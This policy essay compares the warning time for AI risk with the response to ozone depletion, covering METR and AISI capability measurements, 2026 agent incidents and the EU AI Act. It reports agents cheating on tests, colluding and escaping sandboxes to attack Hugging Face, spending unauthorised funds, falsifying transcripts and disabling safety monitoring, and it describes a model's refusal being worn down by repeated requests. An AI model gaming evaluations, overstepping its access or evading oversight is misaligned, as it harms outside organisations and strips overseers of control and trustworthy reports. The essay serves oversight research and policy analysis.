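Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI system than tasks that take them two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between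 early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may have been less impressive than it looked.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added tasks to its test in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made progress look faster. The staff at Halley Bay could use the same kind of instrument for 27 years, but METR cannot keep its test fixed for even two or three years, because newer models become too capable for it to measure.

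### The top of the scale

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model passes nearly all of them, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference article, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes was well below the 16-hour ceiling, but the plausible range still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

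Errors of this size have little effect on timing. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined the uncertainty in its estimates of how long tasks take people, and suggested that correcting for it might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction puts a model about two months behind the original estimate, and a 60% reduction puts it a little over five months behind. Neither delay matters to a regulator deciding whether a four-year review is frequent enough.

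Cheating is a worse problem. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had completed some tasks by cheating. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. When Farman doubted his readings, he could check them against a second spectrophotometer. For a similar check, METR has to write new tasks and pay people to spend days on each.

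Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capabilities that a computer can check were still growing exponentially. The poor results on the two tests are evidence against the fastest versions of an intelligence explosion, because choosing which research to pursue also requires judgement that no computer can check. The evidence would be stronger if judgement had stopped improving,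 but poor results at one date do not show that.

### From capability to harm

The time horizon is the nearest candidate for an AI equivalent of measuring CFCs in the air, but nobody can calculate how many cyberattacks or deaths will follow from a time horizon of 16 hours. Before 1987 chemists could already calculate roughly how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, though they were wrong about Antarctica. An AI capability may do no harm because nobody wants to misuse it, because defenders have the same tools, or because the model fails outside the test. There is no agreed way to measure AI harm directly.

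Several findings suggest that test results overstate what models achieve in practice. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to work from what it sees on a computer screen, partly because its perception is poor. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program checks the result. Technology writer Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such tests with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam argues that from June to October 2026 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

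By contrast, four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was already about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's finding is compatible with Naam's because METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. AI could be speeding up the kind of progress that tests capture while helping much less with messy work. This is the difference between narrow and broad capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

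Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Researchers at any university could check the Halley readings against satellites, but METR's access depends on what each company allows.

### Thresholds crossed in 2026

Since nobody can measure the harm, some companies decide in advance which capabilities will require more precautions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

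On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution according to its system card. *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level on 1 September, less than seven months later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took about a year and a half at their fastest. If a government had responded to the first rating by writing a binding rule at that speed, the rule would have come into force in August 2027, almost a year after the second rating.

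These dates are less reliable than the dates of ozone measurements. The company rates its own models, and it gave the High rating without establishing that the model qualified for it. The capabilities may therefore have appeared further apart in time than the ratings, or closer together.

AISI's figures come from outside the AI companies, and each update has shown faster progress. In late 2025 the UK government announced that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time, for tasks completed with 80% reliability, was 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Over four years, the first estimate implies 64-fold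 growth and the second about 1,200-fold, so a government that relied on the first, made in November, would have had to raise its four-year projection about 18-fold within three months. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss also changed a great deal, but they rose and then fell, and the atmosphere changed little while the committees argued.

AISI's cyber tests can also measure ability only up to a point, because just six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, which is sensible for spotting a trend, but it understates what the models can do, so it is a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe.

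A test result can also go out of date without any new product. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version of the same model. The later version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other, which no model had completed before. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests show only what a model can do against a weak target.

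### A biology trial of older models

The best evidence about AI and biological weapons shows how long sound research takes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, worked with harmless materials. A random draw gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI.

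The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose their own materials. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

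The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group got further through almost every step of the work. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

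The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence because so few people succeeded in either group. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely for those models and those people.

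The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. When the trial began, the strongest model available by METR's time horizon for software tasks was OpenAI's o3, at 121 minutes. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and then Opus 4.6. Software results do not carry over directly to laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors. The UK government had already said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

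Governments thus faced the evidence dilemma on a small scale. The trial was the largest public experiment on the question, so officials had reason to use it, but it was not enough evidence to reassure them about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy must be adaptive and rest on repeated testing of people in real laboratories. This ratchet of testing and policy revision would have to run faster than the trial did. Researchers could perhaps cut the six months of analysis and review to one month, but the eight weeks in the laboratory are harder to shorten. By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial of newer models.

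### How long open-weight models lag

While only closed models have a dangerous capability, their developers can monitor its use, add safeguards or withdraw the model. They permanently lose these options once an open-weight model reaches the same level. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to a figure the research group Epoch AI published in May.

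The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones varies with the skill tested and with who measures it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months overall, from October 2025, and one of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity alone, from October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The figures from Epoch AI and AISI do not consistently show whether the lag is shrinking.

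AISI calls the risk of misuse from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible". Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can often remove that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks at first, but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

The lag is the warning time between a closed model showing a dangerous capability and someone publishing the parameters of an equally capable model. Four months is shorter than the six months' notice that the Montreal Protocol requires before an adjustment becomes binding, so changes under a treaty of that kind would always take effect too late. It may be long enough for companies to repair weaknesses in their software, as AISI recommends, but defenders need to be quick. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that another open-weight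 model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

The four-month lag is an average, and a developer could eliminate it by publishing the parameters of the strongest model in the world. The lag also provides little information about most uses of open-weight models, which are harmless or helpful and include research on AI safety. But because publication is a single decision by a company, a government could require tests first, much as the town waited a year before stocking the lake.

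### Testing before release

Supporters of gradual rules can reply that AI tests give earlier warning than ozone measurements could. The Halley Bay readings recorded damage that had already happened, and even the 1974 prediction came after industry had been selling CFCs for more than forty years. A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has a copy. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

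This reply is strong against misuse, since an attacker needs access to the model. The response can also be faster, because one company can delay a release within days, whereas a treaty needs the agreement of many governments. A short warning time therefore matters less, provided that the company acts on the test result.

Tests give weaker warning when harm can occur before a model's release, as when a company uses a new model in its own research. In 2026 some models also did damage outside the company during the tests. Governments may also learn of the results late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, and it publishes the estimate only once the model is public. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has offered six METR staff access like that of employees, but companies still decide what outside testers see.

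Testers can also miss dangers they did not think to look for. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. A model can fail a task because testers gave it too few tokens or poor tools. In AISI's simulated network attacks, models' performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in its shorter tests.

A model's success on a test of a dangerous ability is more informative than its failure. If it breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability, but if it fails, a more patient attacker might still get it to succeed. Regulators can therefore tighten a limit as soon as a model succeeds, but the fact that tests have so far found nothing is a much weaker reason to start with loose limits.

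## The AI incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In 2026 some tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities in AI caused harm. AI agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out long tasks on their own, left the closed environments where companies were training or testing them and broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents bear on premises 1 to 3 because each has a date when it happened, a date when someone noticed it and a cost of repair. Companies usually contained an incident within days of recognising it and could repair most of the damage, but recognising it often took months.

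### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents entered its production systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

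OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the test its agents were taking after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of unreleased models mainly responsible, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

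The investigation of the cause took until 26 August, when OpenAI and METR both published reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. OpenAI's scoring lacked the check they were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their results.

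Scientists needed more than two years to explain the ozone hole. OpenAI and METR had a plausible explanation of this attack in about six weeks, largely because the agents had written out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI had kept the records.

### Signs before the attack

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

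In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or why they mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

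Premise 1 therefore holds for this case, since the signs came well before the damage, but the people who saw them could not act on them. Something similar happened with NASA's flagged satellite readings in 1983. OpenAI's repairs in early July addressed the weaknesses that the agents had used but not the behaviour itself, so it came back within a day.

### Incidents that stayed hidden for months

Hugging Face noticed its attacker, so that case came to light quickly. Others took much longer.

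| Incident | When it happened | When the public or the victim learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Breach that Google confirmed | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Incident at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Unauthorised payment by an OpenAI model | 26 June | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
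| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI agent's contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |
| OpenAI agents' interference with internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October | 14 to 17 days |

Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident on 10 September. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted Australian government websites, among others.

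OpenAI began publishing its own list of incidents in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 entries by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The company found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it, which OpenAI discovered more than two months later, in September.

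The delays since September look much shorter, which suggests that companies have got better at looking for incidents, but part of the apparent improvement comes from when the list was compiled. By mid-November, an October incident could be on the list only if it had been discovered within six weeks, whereas a May incident had had six months to be discovered. Any October incident that takes as long to discover as the June ones did would still be missing.

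### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

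OpenAI's next pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which an agent in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. The company suspended training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

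Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reported reasons differ. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the model reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors, while Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Inc. Russia, the release of another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also in doubt in November, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

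Two weeks is about a ninth of the best models' time-horizon doubling time, on the four-month estimate, so the training pauses were long enough to repair systems but too short to slow the technology much. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

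Shelving a release is a stronger step, since the company gives up income for as long as the model is shelved. It protects the public from people who would misuse the model, and customers from the model's own misbehaviour. But the incidents in the table involving OpenAI's agents happened during training, testing or internal work, and a company can still use a shelved model for all of these.

### The case that feedback works

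The harm at Hugging Face was small and mostly repairable. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), citing the California complaint, reports that the clean-up took the security team two weeks. The loss of copied data is permanent in principle, because nobody can be sure of recalling it, but this harm is far less serious than the skin cancers caused by ozone depletion.

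The incidents also led OpenAI to require automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and testing where they can use tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its tests in September also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. All this happened within about three months of the break-in, which physically injured nobody.

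The incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of small, correctable failures. They also count against the claim that a system with the wrong aims would hide those aims until it could win, because the agents wrote down their doubts about whether they were allowed to act, then acted anyway, and investigators could read all of it.

The response was fast even when measured strictly. Agents first reached the internet through OpenAI's systems on 26 May, and OpenAI began to contain them 55 days later, on 20 July. Ozone took about 15 years from the report of the hole, roughly a hundred times as long. But models also change much faster than the atmosphere did. If the AI time horizon doubles every four months, and each doubling counts as one doubling of CFC concentrations, OpenAI's 55 days correspond to about 8 years for CFCs, and the 84 days before the Australian government heard about the Medicare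 incident correspond to about 12. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, the figures are about 5 and 7 years. The conversion doesn't measure harm, because nobody knows how harm grows with the time horizon, but it shows how much stronger models can become while an incident goes unnoticed.

The comparison also makes OpenAI's response look better than it was, because the 15 years for ozone ended with the cause under control, whereas 20 July was only the end of one attack. Agents were still escaping in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, so the response was unfinished by the standard applied to ozone.

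### The case that these were the easy failures

OpenAI began investigating only because its agents had also attacked its own systems, which set off the alert of 19 July. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI, since its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI found most of the June incidents months later, during a broad review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Without that noisy attack on a company able to defend itself, the quieter incidents might still be unknown.

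A company that misses misbehaviour during training may also strengthen it. Training rewards a model for a good score, so if a model cheats and the scoring program does not detect it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Bengio wrote on his blog in September that there was reason to believe this had happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's review found that a kind of complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had then reinforced it. In the hospital data case, the AI model that graded the agent's work marked some of its answers correct.

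Faster detection has not always led to a faster response. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That would be four times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most severe alerts. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI may not have rated the alert as severe.

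The strongest reason for doubt is that people found these incidents with tools that a more capable system might defeat. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In October OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its monitoring during two ordinary coding jobs, and that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). There is little evidence that these agents were following a long-term plan. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on models misbehaving openly, and these incidents suggest that they may not do so for long.

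The right reading depends on whether a larger failure would be as easy to notice as these were. The evidence supports a limited version of the optimistic reading. Companies can learn from failures they notice, and they noticed more of them after July than before. The evidence does not show how likely they would be to notice a failure in which the system was trying to avoid detection.

### Whether warning shots lead to lasting rules

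OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the company and the world. People who hope for warning shots argue that governments rarely act against a danger they have only read about. Chesterman similarly thinks that global institutions change after crises. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is a good example. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents, and it came into force the following month.

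Anthony Downs (1972), an American political economist, gives a reason for pessimism in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that public alarm about a problem rises quickly after a dramatic event, then fades as people realise what a solution would cost. Rules that outlast the alarm can still be weakened later. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, but in 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in 2023, though experts dispute whether the original rules would have saved it.

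A warning shot can even make people less careful. Engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals on flights before 1986, when a seal failed and Challenger broke apart. Because every earlier shuttle had returned safely, they had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The advice of 27 June not to stop the ExploitGym test looks like a small instance of it. A society that has survived twenty contained escapes could likewise conclude that escapes are normal.

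Miotti calls for action before the next warning shot. A practical objection is that strict rules have seldom passed without a visible harm. But the next event may be too large to recover from, so governments that wait are counting on one large enough to prompt strict rules and small enough to recover from, which nobody can ensure.

By mid-November, the public response to the attack consisted mainly of investigations, a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued on 16 November, 128 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He wants a court to order changes in how the company tests its models. OpenAI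 replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Companies, by contrast, acted within weeks. OpenAI said after the attack that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, "largely as a research question", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such cases, with six reports. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework as easily as it adopted it, whereas the Chernobyl convention and the Montreal Protocol lasted because states had bound themselves to them. Four months is too short to tell whether the response to AI will become binding or stay voluntary. A better test than the number of announcements will be whether any of the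 new practices becomes compulsory and remains in force after the first time it makes a company give up a release.

The measures adopted so far mostly produce information, as did the Chernobyl convention, which closed no reactors. Such rules are the easiest to pass after an alarm because they cost industry little. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to go further by logging incidents systematically and letting independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst. Aviation has such investigators, and in most countries the law gives them their powers. In the investigation of July's attack, by contrast, OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR said that it stood by its conclusions, and that its judgement calls in drafting the report had taken account of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

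### Rates, undetected incidents and severity

Calculating a rate of AI incidents requires a count of incidents and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened, and neither exists. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference reflects which companies had published detailed reports and is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also picked the cases it found most interesting in a quick, informal review, so the list cannot be used to estimate frequency.

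The July test ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the company found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions. ChatGPT users should therefore expect far fewer such incidents than the testers saw, while research laboratories may need to expect more.

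By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but according to the complaint it had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the figure includes only the incidents that the company had found.

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second sample and see how many are already marked. If two independent searches of a company's records found n₁ and n₂ incidents, with m in both, the estimated total would be

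n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose a company found 80 incidents, and outsiders searching the same period found 40, of which 20 were already on the company's list. The estimated total would be 160, so both searches would have missed 60 incidents. The outsiders' numbers are invented, because nobody has yet published such a search. The estimate would probably be too low, since both teams would use similar software and miss similar incidents. OpenAI has begun to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations study its internal systems. A useful second count would need wider access than Apollo appears to have, because Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

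Small incidents are a poor guide to how bad a large one would be. Seismologists can use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur, because in most regions an earthquake one magnitude stronger is about ten times rarer, and the earth's crust hardly changes from one decade to the next. AI models change too quickly for this kind of estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack in July, and by early September OpenAI had begun to replace it with the Critical-rated GPT-6 Astra.

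## How fast AI rules and draft AI treaties can be tightened

Most of the response to the incidents of 2026 came from the companies themselves. A ratchet also requires somebody who can tighten binding limits while there is still time. That depends on who measures the danger, who decides on a change, how long the change takes to become binding, and whether limits can loosen as well as tighten. The binding rules now in force take from several months to a few years to change, while companies can rewrite their own policies at will. The quickest binding procedures exist only in drafts that no government has adopted.

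### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the strongest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

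The Act presumes that a model belongs to the strongest group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. Developers measure this themselves. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they have reached it, and they may argue that their model is an exception.

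The Commission can change the threshold and the list of high-risk uses by a *delegated act*, a rule it writes under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council of member states. The act takes effect after three months unless either of them objects, and they can extend that period by another three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, a copy of the legal text. This is the nearest EU equivalent to an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, and the waiting period is no longer than the Protocol's six months. But either Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power altogether.

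The European Commission must update the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still the original 10²⁵, according to the Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 51*. If training efficiency has kept tripling every year, a developer could by then have built a model as capable as one trained at the threshold in 2024 with about a ninth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

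It is also unclear whether an update would tighten the rules or loosen them. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced current models, so the Commission could justify raising the threshold as the best models improve. Models that counted as risky in 2024 would then no longer be covered, even though they had not become any safer. The Montreal Protocol would have had the same defect if it had covered only whichever gas on the market was most destructive at the time.

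Changing the list of banned practices requires new legislation, which can take months even when lawmakers hurry. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline.

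The Omnibus loosened some rules and tightened others. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its "most consequential change". The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late, not because anyone had found the systems safer than lawmakers had thought. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

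The Act also has a review cycle, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*, with a yearly check of the lists of banned and high-risk practices and a broader report every four years from 2028, the same interval as the ozone assessments. The first yearly check, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026. Commission staff had analysed 3,791 incident reports, but only up to May 2025, a year before publication, so the evidence predated every AI break-in of 2026. One member state suggested banning AI systems that develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk and marked the idea for monitoring.

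Most member states that the Commission consulted thought it was too early to amend either list, because enforcement had not begun and there was no practical experience yet. A review that waits for that experience cannot lead to tighter rules until after enforcement begins. The Montreal Protocol's panels could find a gap in a limit before anyone had enforced it, because they monitored the atmosphere as well as the rules. The Commission's report did identify the gap on intimate images, but it came out two weeks after Parliament and the Council had reached their deal on the Omnibus.

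### Audits, an accord and a company policy

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028, at least 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state legislature can tighten or loosen the law. A bill that passes after 31 May cannot take effect before June of the following year unless three fifths of each house agree, so a binding response to a finding made in June would normally take about a year.

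President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence much sooner, on 29 September 2026, less than three months after the attack. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so each company decides how strictly to apply it and how long to stay in it.

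A company can loosen a limit it has set for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of stronger models if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, since a lone pause may let a less careful rival take the lead. But that also means the pledge was weakest in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

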